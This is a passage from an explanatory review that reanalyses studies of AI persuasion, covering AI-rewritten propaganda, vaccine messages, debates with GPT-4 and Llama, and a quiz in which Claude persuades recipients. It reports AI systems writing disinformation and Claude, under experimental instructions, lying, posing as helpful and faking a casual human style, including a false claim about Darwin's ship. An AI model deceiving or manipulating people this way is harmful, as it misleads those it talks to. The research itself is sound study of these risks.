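The articles also covered more topics. The researchers estimated the mix of topics in each article and calculated its entropy, which is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as an article divides more evenly among several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues call almost twice as high, though the increase is about 55%. Because they calculated entropy separately for each article, the average could be zero even for a site that covered many topics, if each article covered only one. The change in sources is clearer evidence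 of breadth. Before the switch, the operators depended on a few outlets whose stories already had the slant they wanted. With AI, they could take stories from Fox News or Russian-language state media and have the model add the slant or translate them.

To find out whether quality suffered, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 Americans. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so. Readers also found the website about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale and a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points.

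This is useful evidence because the operators, not researchers, decided how to use the AI. But it doesn't compare AI with human propagandists, because the earlier articles were copies of other outlets' stories, and the later ones were AI rewrites that kept the facts and quotations of stories from a different set of sources. With ten articles per period, the survey could easily have missed a modest loss or gain in persuasiveness. It does make it unlikely that the AI made the articles much less persuasive, and the operators might have accepted a small loss anyway in exchange for publishing more than twice as many articles.

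### Newer experiments on text that people and AI write together

GPT-3 needed help to stay on topic. Researchers have since studied more capable models as writing assistants for people who want to express their own views.

For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults write a paragraph explaining their opinion on a political proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their view. In June 2026, the researchers showed both kinds of paragraph to 7,996 new readers. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 0–100 scale than the paragraphs the same people had written themselves.

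The size of this advantage depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer. The researchers tested persuasion on two groups of 200 pairs of paragraphs. In the first group, earlier readers had seen the writer very differently in the two versions, for instance as more confident or better informed in one of them. In the second, their impressions had barely differed. The AI-assisted paragraphs were 2.87 points more persuasive in the first group and no more persuasive in the second. Because the researchers deliberately chose these extremes, 1.41 points is not the advantage in a typical pair. The AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph had made a weak impression, so much of its advantage probably came from helping poor writers.

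The experiment provides little evidence about what the humans contributed. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. No group in the persuasion test read the AI paragraphs without the edits, so the test can't show whether editing made them more or less persuasive. The writers were asked to explain an opinion, not to persuade anyone, which may have made their own paragraphs less persuasive.

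AI assistance did not bring more support to petitions on the petition website Change.org. In 2023 the site introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, and released it in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks earlier than in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used the delay to compare how petitions changed in countries with and without the tool. They estimate that it wrote over half of the petitions in the countries that had it.

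Independent raters found petitions from the AI period more persuasive by 0.86 standard deviations. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to Australia (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3), and the share that reached ten signatures didn't improve either. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the AI petitions may have been well written but less specific, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people who felt less ownership of a petition promoted it less. If the last explanation is right, the texts could have been more persuasive and still gained no more support because fewer people saw them. So the result doesn't refute the gain in the British experiment, but it does show that petitions rated more persuasive don't necessarily gain more support.

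In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), teams of two people and teams of one person and an AI created ads, which the researchers ran on X. After 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks, they found no overall difference in performance between the two kinds of team. The researchers tested no ads made by AI alone, so they couldn't measure what the human partner added. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) reports that people who used AI to answer vaccine-skeptical posts rated their own replies as more effective, but less authentic in tone, than people who wrote alone did. These ratings don't show whether the replies changed skeptics' minds.

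None of these studies compared the persuasiveness of the same AI text before and after a person revised it, so it remains unknown whether rewriting makes AI text more persuasive. People did improve GPT-3's results by discarding articles that missed the point or by writing a clearer prompt, which took its articles from slightly less persuasive than the propaganda to about as persuasive. This help probably matters less now. In the test of 24 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the largest models of early 2024 stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side every time, so a human checker would have few failures to remove. People could still help by choosing the most persuasive of several competent messages, but they seem to be only slightly better than chance at it.

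## AI health messages against public health agencies and human storytellers

Discarding bad outputs mattered even more for vaccination messages than for propaganda. *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared COVID-19 vaccination messages written by GPT-3 with messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency. The experiments ran in the second half of 2021. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it contained nothing about COVID-19 or its vaccines.

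### How the researchers chose the messages

Karinshak and colleagues counted a message as usable without editing if it was accurate, concerned COVID-19 vaccination and recognizably promoted healthy behavior. With simple prompts such as "You should get a COVID-19 vaccine because:", only 4 of 30 messages were usable. Adding two sample health messages to the prompt raised this to 16 of 52, and a version of GPT-3 built to follow instructions produced 2 usable messages out of 10. The failures included a warning about rubella and a message falsely claiming that US regulators had approved a nasal spray vaccine against COVID-19.

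From the messages that passed, the researchers picked ten on a range of themes to represent the AI's best output. They took ten CDC messages from the agency's communication toolkit and recent social media posts, and assumed that all were of professional quality. The experiment compares roughly the best tenth of GPT-3's output with ordinary CDC messages. This is a reasonable test for an agency whose staff would check every draft, but it reveals little about how GPT-3 would perform without supervision. The researchers chose the messages before any reader rated them, so the winner's curse didn't inflate the scores as it did for the best propaganda articles.

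A more serious problem is that the two sets of messages had different purposes. Six of the ten GPT-3 messages urge the reader to get vaccinated, but only two of the CDC's do. The other CDC posts include an explanation of how mRNA vaccines work, a statement that a fever after the injection is normal, and advice on how to talk to hesitant friends and relatives. One of the questions was whether a message gave readers an important reason to get vaccinated, and posts like these can hardly score well on it.

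One GPT-3 message also contained a promise that a health agency would have to avoid, that antibodies would go to work right away "so that you don't get sick". Another included the caveat that no vaccine guarantees complete protection. Readers who don't know that the first claim is too strong may well find it more convincing.

### What readers thought of them

The first comparison involved 852 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one message without being told who wrote it, rated its effectiveness and the strength of its argument, and then reported their attitude toward vaccination. The table shows the average answers.

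| Measure | Vaccinated, CDC message | Vaccinated, GPT-3 message | Unvaccinated, CDC message | Unvaccinated, GPT-3 message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| Argument strength (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 4.17 | 2.76 | 3.05 |
| Attitude to vaccination (−4 to 4) | 3.46 | 3.61 | −0.39 | 0.50 |

The researchers had predicted that the CDC's messages would do better, but GPT-3's scored higher on all three measures, with each difference reported as statistically significant. Those results depend on how much weight the unvaccinated readers get. The reported tests match an analysis that gives vaccinated and unvaccinated readers equal weight, although about two-thirds of the readers were vaccinated. In a plain average over all readers, GPT-3's lead shrinks to 0.08 points for effectiveness, 0.12 for argument strength and 0.27 for attitude, and none of these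 differences would be significant. Equal weighting is defensible, since unvaccinated people are the ones a campaign needs to persuade, but it makes the result depend largely on 258 unvaccinated readers.

The first two measures are only ratings of the message. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled this study's effectiveness ratings with results from other studies, but they warn that such ratings may overstate persuasion because people give socially desirable answers or imagine how they would react.

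The attitude question comes closer to measuring persuasion. Among unvaccinated readers, GPT-3's lead was 0.89 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.5. But Karinshak and colleagues didn't ask for attitudes beforehand and had no control condition, so the GPT-3 messages may have made readers more favorable to vaccination, or some CDC posts, such as the one about fever, may have made them less so.

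### What changed when messages carried a label

The researchers then showed the same messages, without links and hashtags, to 1,496 other people. They labeled each message as coming from the CDC, a doctor or an AI, or gave no source, regardless of who wrote it.

| Label | Effectiveness, CDC text | Effectiveness, GPT-3 text | Attitude, CDC text | Attitude, GPT-3 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | 3.61 | 2.29 | 2.80 |
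| CDC | 3.59 | 3.50 | 2.76 | 2.49 |
| Doctor | 3.45 | 3.47 | 2.52 | 2.73 |
| AI | 3.45 | 3.28 | 2.49 | 2.38 |

Without labels, GPT-3's messages again did significantly better than the CDC's on every measure. Karinshak and colleagues conclude that readers preferred GPT-3's messages except when they carried the AI label. The effectiveness ratings don't fully support this, because the CDC's messages scored slightly higher when both sets carried the CDC label. Averaged over the four labels, the two sets were practically equal in perceived effectiveness, though GPT-3's scored slightly higher on argument strength.

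The second row is the most relevant to the CDC because an agency normally publishes under its own name. It shows no evidence that replacing the CDC's posts with GPT-3's would have helped. But the experiment averaged 187 readers for each combination of text and label, so it could have missed a modest gain or loss.

The AI label reduced the perceived effectiveness of GPT-3's messages from 3.61 to 3.28 but made no difference to the CDC's. Attitudes to vaccination did not differ significantly between labels. The label therefore affected opinions of the messages more clearly than opinions of the vaccine, which fits the later finding that AI labels on policy messages didn't reduce their persuasive effects. The researchers excluded 120 people who couldn't name the source they had seen, so the label's effect would probably be smaller on social media, where many people would scroll past it without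 noticing.

Readers trusted AI much less than the CDC or doctors (3.10 on a five-point scale, against 3.77 and 3.98). After adjusting for trust, the researchers found that AI-labeled messages got the highest ratings, and they interpret this as evidence that distrust explains the penalty for AI labels. But a trust score of 3.8 is unusually high for AI and slightly below average for doctors, so the adjustment compares people who are enthusiastic about AI with people who are mildly skeptical of doctors, and the enthusiasts may simply give higher ratings.

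### Stories instead of appeals

Health campaigns also use stories, which can persuade people who would resist a direct appeal. Researchers call a reader's absorption in a story "transportation". In theory, absorbed readers do less counterarguing (raising objections in their minds), which makes them easier to persuade.

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, took stories that people had written for earlier research and had GPT-4 write its own versions from descriptions of those studies, so the topic and persuasive aim of each story were already set. In a Discover Magazine article, *Your Next Favorite Story Won't Be Written by AI*, Chu and Liu say that more than 2,000 people took part in the three experiments. Half of the stories were labeled as written by AI and half as written by a human, regardless of who wrote them.

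According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, readers in the first and third experiments were about equally absorbed by the GPT-4 and human versions, but argued less with GPT-4's. In the second experiment, GPT-4's version absorbed readers less than the human one, and they argued with both about equally.

In their magazine article, Chu and Liu describe the human stories as generally more absorbing. That goes further than the abstract, which reports a difference in only one of the three experiments. Perhaps the human stories also scored slightly higher in the other two, but not by enough to rule out chance.

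These results don't fit the theory neatly, because GPT-4's stories met less resistance in two experiments without being more absorbing in either. If absorption were the main thing that stopped readers from raising objections, the stories that met less resistance should have been more absorbing. Chu and Liu suggest that the logical coherence of GPT-4's stories made them believable, which would leave readers with less to object to. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' readers found GPT-3's policy messages more logical than the human ones but less vivid.

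GPT-4's stories drew fewer objections but were not clearly more persuasive. Chu and Liu found that they often matched the human stories in persuasiveness. Hölbling and colleagues included two of the outcomes in their analysis, support for a policy (348 readers) and intentions to act (386 readers). Their regression implies that the human stories did better on these by only about 0.05 standard deviations on average. With that many readers, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so the human stories could have been anywhere from 0.1 standard deviations less persuasive to 0.2 more persuasive. The result is compatible with the two being equally persuasive but doesn't establish it.

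GPT-4 fell short mainly in style. It wrote longer sentences and paragraphs, and the human writers varied their style more. Chu and Liu attribute the weakness to a lack of creativity and lived experience, but their experiments didn't isolate either. They acknowledge that a better prompt might produce more varied sentences. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu says that AI "does not write like a master writer", but the experiments didn't include master writers. The human stories came from social science studies, so a novelist or screenwriter might have beaten GPT-4 by much more.

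The AI label had a larger negative effect here than in the vaccination experiment. Readers who saw the label were less absorbed in the story, argued back more and held beliefs less in line with it, regardless of who had written it. One possible reason is that readers can judge an argument on its merits, while a story about illness loses some of its force if they think nobody lived through it. The two experiments also differed in their topics, models and measures, so this comparison can't establish why the label's effect differed.

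### Judging whether a tweet is true

For *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write accurate and false tweets about subjects such as vaccine safety and climate change, and collected real tweets by Twitter users. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3 complied with 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets and 80 of 102 requests for false ones.

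The researchers then asked 697 people in Britain, Ireland, the United States, Canada and Australia whether each tweet was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Respondents couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from those by real users. They were slightly worse at recognizing false tweets when GPT-3 had written them, with an average score of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for human tweets. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.0032). If the scores are read as shares of correct answers, people mistook 11% of GPT-3's false tweets for true ones, compared with 8% of the human ones.

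Respondents also recognized accurate tweets more often when GPT-3 had written them, which explains the brackets in the paper's title. Together, the two results mean that people were more likely to call a GPT-3 tweet true, whether or not it was. GPT-3's tweets may have been clearer or sounded more authoritative. They may also have made different claims from the human tweets, and modest falsehoods are harder to spot than wild ones.

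Calling a tweet true is different from being persuaded by it. A reader who already believes that vaccines cause autism may mark a false tweet saying so as true, even though the tweet didn't change their mind. Another reader may correctly mark the tweet as false and still feel a little less sure about vaccinating a child.

Asking people to find false tweets also makes them more careful than usual, since people scrolling through a feed often don't consider whether a post is true. It's unclear whether the 3-point difference would grow or disappear in ordinary use.

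Other research on the credibility of AI text has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues cite two studies in which people found AI-written news or disinformation at least as credible as human-written text, and one in which people judged AI-generated fake news less accurate than fake news written by humans. Spitale and colleagues' result may therefore depend on the texts they chose, even as a finding about credibility.

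### Changed minds or ratings?

More recent studies of vaccine messages have often still measured judgments of quality. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could improve vaccination appeals. Participants compared pairs of messages and said which was more persuasive. A German study of flu vaccination, described by SciCommBites, asked people to judge the strength and correctness of arguments by AI and by experts.

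*AI vs. Human Voices* (2024) measured attitudes in an experiment on debunking myths about COVID-19 vaccination. A human voice influenced listeners more than an AI voice did, especially when the message was a story. The experiment tested delivery rather than writing, so it doesn't contradict the near tie between GPT-4's stories and human ones. A clinic's automated phone call could be less persuasive than a nurse's call, even with the same script. Synthetic voices have improved since, so the gap may have narrowed.

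Researchers have also built AI systems that do more than write messages. Noels and colleagues list a chatbot that discusses meat consumption, a counseling system for preventing sexually transmitted infections and an app that intervenes when people overuse their phones. Only a trial comparing such a system with human counselors could show whether it can replace them.

The evidence that AI can match people at changing minds about health therefore comes mainly from two studies. Chu and Liu found no clear difference between AI and human messages in readers' policy support and intentions. Karinshak and colleagues' attitude results favored GPT-3 when messages had no label, but the study did not measure attitudes before reading or include a control group. The other findings concern how readers judged the messages. Readers rated GPT-3's messages above the CDC's for effectiveness and argument strength,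 and in a third study they were slightly more likely to judge false tweets accurate when GPT-3 had written them. None of the three studies recorded whether anyone got vaccinated or changed a health habit.

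## GPT-4 against human opponents in live debates

In the experiments described so far, the human writers could not respond to their readers. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired each of 900 American participants with either GPT-4 or another person for a ten-minute written debate. In half of the debates, they gave the opponent some personal data about the participant. The experiment ran from December 2023 to April 2024.

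### How the debates worked

Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The software then gave each pair one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and randomly decided who would argue for and who against. The debate had four timed stages:

1. In the screening stage (1 minute), participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would argue.
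2. In the opening (4 minutes), they wrote their main arguments.
3. In the rebuttal (3 minutes), they answered their opponent's arguments.
4. In the conclusion (3 minutes), they replied to the rebuttal or repeated their first points.

Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

The experiment had twelve conditions, which combined two kinds of opponent (human or GPT-4), the presence or absence of personal data, and three levels of opinion strength. Each condition had 50 debates. When two people debated with personal data, only one saw the other's data, and the researchers measured the opinion of the person whose data was shown. The analysis included 750 people, with 300 from human debates without personal data and 150 from each of the other three combinations of opponent and data.

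GPT-4's prompt limited it to one or two sentences per stage, so it wrote less than the humans. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the AI messages were longer than the human ones. If longer arguments persuade better, GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in these debates.

Participants also wrote their own arguments before reading any from their opponent, which recipients of static messages don't do. The researchers suspect that people partly persuaded themselves by writing. This may explain why, on average, people moved away from their opponent's position in every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with personal data. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives the average change as −0.22 points on the five-point scale for people who debated a human and +0.14 for people who debated GPT-4 with personal data.

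The difference between those figures, 0.36 points, is the AI advantage, equal to about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. But there was no control condition, such as a group that wrote arguments without facing an opponent, so the persuasive effect of either opponent is unknown. The +0.14 also has a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.33, which includes zero. GPT-4 clearly did better than the human opponents, but it's less clear that it moved people toward its side.

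### What the 64.4% means

The paper's main result is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Each recipient debated either GPT-4 or a human, so the figure compares results across different recipients.

If two people start with the same opinion, and one debates a GPT-4 that has their personal data while the other debates a human who has no data, the one who debated GPT-4 ends up closer to their opponent's side 64.4% of the time. This figure excludes ties, where both people end up equally close to their opponent's side.

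This percentage is another way of expressing an odds ratio. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 64.4% chance corresponds to odds of

0.644 / 0.356 = 1.81.

Salvi and colleagues report the same result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent, with a 95% interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. This converts to a probability of 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%, with an interval from 55.8% to 72.3%.

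The conversion is exact only for an outcome with two values, such as whether someone ends the debate at 4 or above. On the full five-point scale, the same odds ratio gives a slightly smaller share, about 62% if the answers after human debates are spread evenly over the scale.

GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that were not ties. If 40% of pairs were ties, it would be ahead in 39% of all pairs and the human in 21%. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive", which is a different claim.

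The 81% is also easy to misread because it is an increase in odds. If 30% of people end up agreeing with a human opponent, their odds of agreeing are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. Raising these by 81% gives odds of 0.78, or a probability of about 44%. About 14 more people in every hundred would agree with GPT-4, a relative increase of a little under half.

### Did the personal data help?

The table compares each kind of opponent with humans who had no personal data. The last column converts the odds to a share of untied pairs, as above.

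| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% interval | Share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 54.9% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 45.7% |

Without personal data, GPT-4 did slightly better than the humans, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval is too wide to support Salvi and colleagues' description of the two as on par, since it includes an advantage almost as large as the one GPT-4 had with the data. Humans who received the data did slightly worse than humans who didn't, which could also be due to chance.

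The experiment doesn't establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, despite the difference between the first two rows of the table. The paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without data (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in their *Author Correction* that this came from a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). If the data made no difference, the best estimate of GPT-4's lead over humans would lie between the two figures in the table, at roughly 50% higher odds.

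The corrected paper still says that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Testing this requires comparing how the information changed each one's odds. It multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.49 and the humans' by 0.84, a ratio of about 1.8. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% interval of 1.0 to 3.1 for this ratio, so the evidence is borderline. The humans also had to read and apply the information without any extra time.

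Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's style was much the same with and without the personal data. They suggest that the data instead affected which issues it raised with each opponent, but they didn't test this.

Other research on personal data is mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three methods: putting the data in the prompt, training the model on conversations that included the data, and having a second model use the data to choose the most persuasive of several replies. The last two methods used much richer data than GPT-4 had in the debates, including recipients' initial opinions and their reasons for them. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), personalization had only a small effect compared with the effects of the model's size, its training and the rhetorical strategy in its prompt. Noels and colleagues describe another experiment, in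 which GPT-4 messages tailored to individual readers were not necessarily more persuasive than good generic ones.

Some results are more favorable to personalization. *Tailored to you* also describes a study in which people found messages that ChatGPT had matched to their psychological profiles more persuasive than unmatched ones, and were willing to pay or donate more. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse. A persuader with inaccurate data about people may therefore do better not to personalize.

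A persuader in a live conversation can also learn about the recipient without being given any data. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that people seemed to volunteer information about themselves to both human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 model. Learning about an opponent this way was harder in Salvi and colleagues' debates, where the opponent might be arguing for a position they didn't hold. Knowing their political affiliation may have been more useful there than in an ordinary conversation, where people say what they think.

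### Strong opinions and suspicions of AI

GPT-4 with personal data had a clear lead on topics with low and medium opinion strength. On high-strength topics, the odds were 64.2% higher, but the interval (−14.7% to +216.1%) was too wide to show whether strong opinions made any difference. A second analysis followed the original plan and left out the humans with personal data. In that analysis, the lead was significant at all three levels.

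The levels also correlated very poorly with the strength of participants' own opinions, according to the earlier version of the paper. They came from a separate survey of 60 people, and abortion and the death penalty fell in the lowest group while school uniforms fell in the highest.

Participants correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI in about three out of four debates. When the opponent was human, they guessed correctly only 52% of the time, no better than chance. Many people who faced GPT-4 therefore suspected an AI, unlike the readers of Bai and colleagues' GPT-3 messages.

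Participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement with that opponent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede a point when they don't think they are losing to a human, or that they may take a well-argued case as a sign of AI. Adjusting for participants' guesses about their opponent reduced the lead of GPT-4 with personal data only slightly, from 81.2% to 70.2%. But participants guessed after the debate, which could already have changed their minds, so the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of suspecting an AI.

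### How well the humans could argue

The software assigned sides at random, so many human opponents had to defend positions they didn't believe in. This could have weakened their arguments, a disadvantage GPT-4 didn't share because it has no personal beliefs. The researchers therefore compared GPT-4 with only those humans who agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4's lead should have shrunk if insincerity explained it, but the odds were 122.8% higher for GPT-4 with personal data, with a wide interval (6.2% to 367.3%). Insincerity is thus unlikely to explain the whole lead, but the sample is too small to show whether it explains part of it.

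The human opponents also had little reason to try hard. Everyone earned about $3.15 for taking part, whether or not they persuaded anyone. The researchers told participants to be as persuasive as possible, but a bonus might have produced better arguments.

The time limits also put the humans at a disadvantage, since GPT-4 could write its one or two sentences in a few seconds. They made the debates more like a fast online argument than a discussion in which people can look things up or return the next day. Participants were anonymous strangers, so the humans could not draw on friendship, reputation or shared history, which help people persuade one another in everyday life.

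Some participants may have used AI despite a ban. The researchers discarded 20 debates that showed signs of AI use or plagiarism and 13 with unacceptable or incomplete answers, and replaced them using new participants. Any AI use they missed would have made the human opponents more like GPT-4 and probably narrowed the gap in persuasiveness.

### Experienced debaters and the people who judge them

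Salvi and colleagues suggested that future experiments include people with experience in competitive debating. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 20 experienced debaters argue against Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024. They held 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it, with six turns each. Five people then read each debate without knowing who the debaters were, chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

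Llama won 51.2% of the time and had the sixth-highest average score among the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as them on most questions of substance, such as convincingness, evidence and originality.

Five people judged each of the 100 debates, so 51.2% is 256 of 500 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 47% to 56%. The true interval is wider because people judging the same debate would often have agreed. So the model was competitive with these debaters, but the result doesn't show which side was better.

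The ranking is even less certain. The human debaters averaged only five debates each, so an easy motion or a weak performance could move any of them several places.

More importantly, the raters judged who had won, which is different from being persuaded. Someone who opposes a motion can decide that its supporter argued better and still oppose it. The raters were also observers, whereas Salvi and colleagues measured the opinions of the debaters themselves.

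In a match between Project Debater, an AI system that IBM built before ChatGPT, and the human debater Harish Natarajan, most of the audience found the AI more informative, but opinion shifted toward Natarajan's side. According to the forum post *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, 58% of the audience thought the AI had provided more enriching content, against 20% for Natarajan. Yet support for the AI's side fell from 79% to 62%, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%. The contest for votes was uneven, because the AI's side had started with far more supporters to lose.

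Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their opinions before and after reading. Opinions tended to shift toward the side the rater had chosen as the winner, whether Llama or a human. This suggests that verdicts and persuasion were related, though raters may have picked the winner because it had changed their minds. The result doesn't show whether Llama changed minds more than the humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem in a later experiment with champion debaters by measuring the attitudes of the people the debaters argued with.

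### Conversations in Hebrew

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, dropped the debate format. They had 200 Hebrew speakers consider five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, including child allowances, the power of the courts and a tax on fatty foods. Half of the participants discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram, with no time limit or fixed order of turns. The other half read a paragraph on each question. In each format, a human wrote the messages or paragraphs for half of the participants, and a bot based on GPT-4 wrote them for the other half.

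The researchers gave each bot a random name, gender, occupation and set of opinions. In the live chats, a second model shortened each of the bot's messages and adapted it to the participant's writing style. Unlike Salvi and colleagues, the researchers told participants in advance whether they would be chatting with a human or a bot, because they feared that people who discovered a bot halfway through would lose interest.

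The table shows the share of answers that changed from yes to no or from no to yes.

| Format | Human | GPT-4 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversation | 23.6% | 19.2% | −4.4 |
| Paragraphs | 21.2% | 18.4% | −2.8 |

Neither difference between human and bot is significant, nor is the difference between conversations and paragraphs, but each group had only 50 people. If all 250 answers in a group are treated as independent, the difference in the live conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 points in the humans' favor to 3 points in the bot's. The real uncertainty is greater because each person gave five answers. The order was reversed in two smaller preliminary experiments, where more answers changed after a chat with the bot (23.6%) than after a chat with a person (21%).

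Havin and Kleinman also report Bayes factors of 3.42 for conversations and 7.69 for paragraphs, which they interpret as favoring no difference between human and bot. They label these with the symbol that normally means evidence for a difference, but their interpretation is consistent with the small differences they found. The 3.42 for conversations is still fairly weak support for equality.

A changed answer isn't always a sign of persuasion, either. The researchers counted changes in both directions, including people who initially agreed with their partner and then switched to the opposite answer. They argue that opinions changed significantly because the share of changed answers was above zero. But that share can't be negative, and without a control group it's unclear how many answers would have changed anyway. People who initially disagreed with their partner were generally more likely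 to change their answers than people who agreed, especially in live conversations and with bots. This difference is better evidence, and it suggests that the partner had some influence.

The human partners were told only to cover all five topics and stop when they felt they had finished, and they were not trying to persuade anyone in particular. The people who wrote the human paragraphs had just written down their opinions. The bot in the live chats was told to be assertive, give examples and acknowledge counterarguments. It therefore did about as well as people having an ordinary conversation, and those people might have changed more minds if they had been paid to do so.

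## Language models against paid human persuaders in a quiz

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues offered human persuaders bonuses for success, which the experiments with live debates and Hebrew conversations had not done. Recipients could also earn a bonus for answering quiz questions correctly. The experiment was held on February 10, 2025, with 1,242 Americans and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the AI persuader. In 2026 the researchers added a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and renamed the paper *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

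### How the quiz worked

About 180 people took the quiz alone as the control condition. Roughly 350 others took it while chatting with a human persuader, and about as many while chatting with Claude. Everyone answered ten questions with two options each, drawn from a pool of 54. Some were true-or-false trivia, such as whether the first man to swim across the English Channel had the last name Ederle (false, because Gertrude Ederle was the first woman to do it). Others paired the right answer with an invented one. For example, one asked whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilization lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than it was that day.

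For each question, the persuader secretly received a random instruction to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Recipients knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input might or might not be helpful. The persuaders saw the right answers, except on forecasting questions, where they saw the trend of the past two weeks. The two sides took turns writing and had two to three minutes per question.

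Under its instructions, Claude could lie, had to pretend that it was always steering its partner toward the right answer, and had to write short, casual messages with occasional typos. When Claude had to deny that Darwin sailed on the Beagle, it told one partner that Darwin's ship was the Endeavour and Captain Cook's was the Beagle, the reverse of the truth. A human persuader with the same task claimed that Darwin sailed on the Terrier and that the ship was named after its builder's favorite breed of dog.

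### Compliance and what people would have answered anyway

Claude got recipients to choose its assigned answer more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. The table shows compliance rates as a share of answers, and the AI advantage in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval in parentheses.

| Persuader argued for | Human | Claude | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
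| the right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| the wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Overall | 59.9% | 67.5% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |

These rates include recipients who would have given the same answer without being persuaded. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so recipients who completely ignored their chat partners would still have "complied" with about 70% of the attempts to steer them toward the right answer and about 30% of the attempts to steer them toward the wrong one. Most of the human persuaders' 85% compliance rate for right answers therefore comes from recipients who would have answered correctly anyway.

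For the overall rate, the baseline is 50%. Half of the attempts on average were truthful and half deceptive, so someone who ignored the persuader would comply

½ × 70.2 + ½ × 29.8 = 50% of the time.

Without persuasion, the compliance rate would be 50% however much the person knows, because every answer has an even chance of matching the persuader's assignment. Claude thus raised compliance by about 17.5 points and the human persuaders raised it by about 9.9. Claude's persuasive effect was about three-quarters larger than theirs, although its compliance rate was only an eighth higher.

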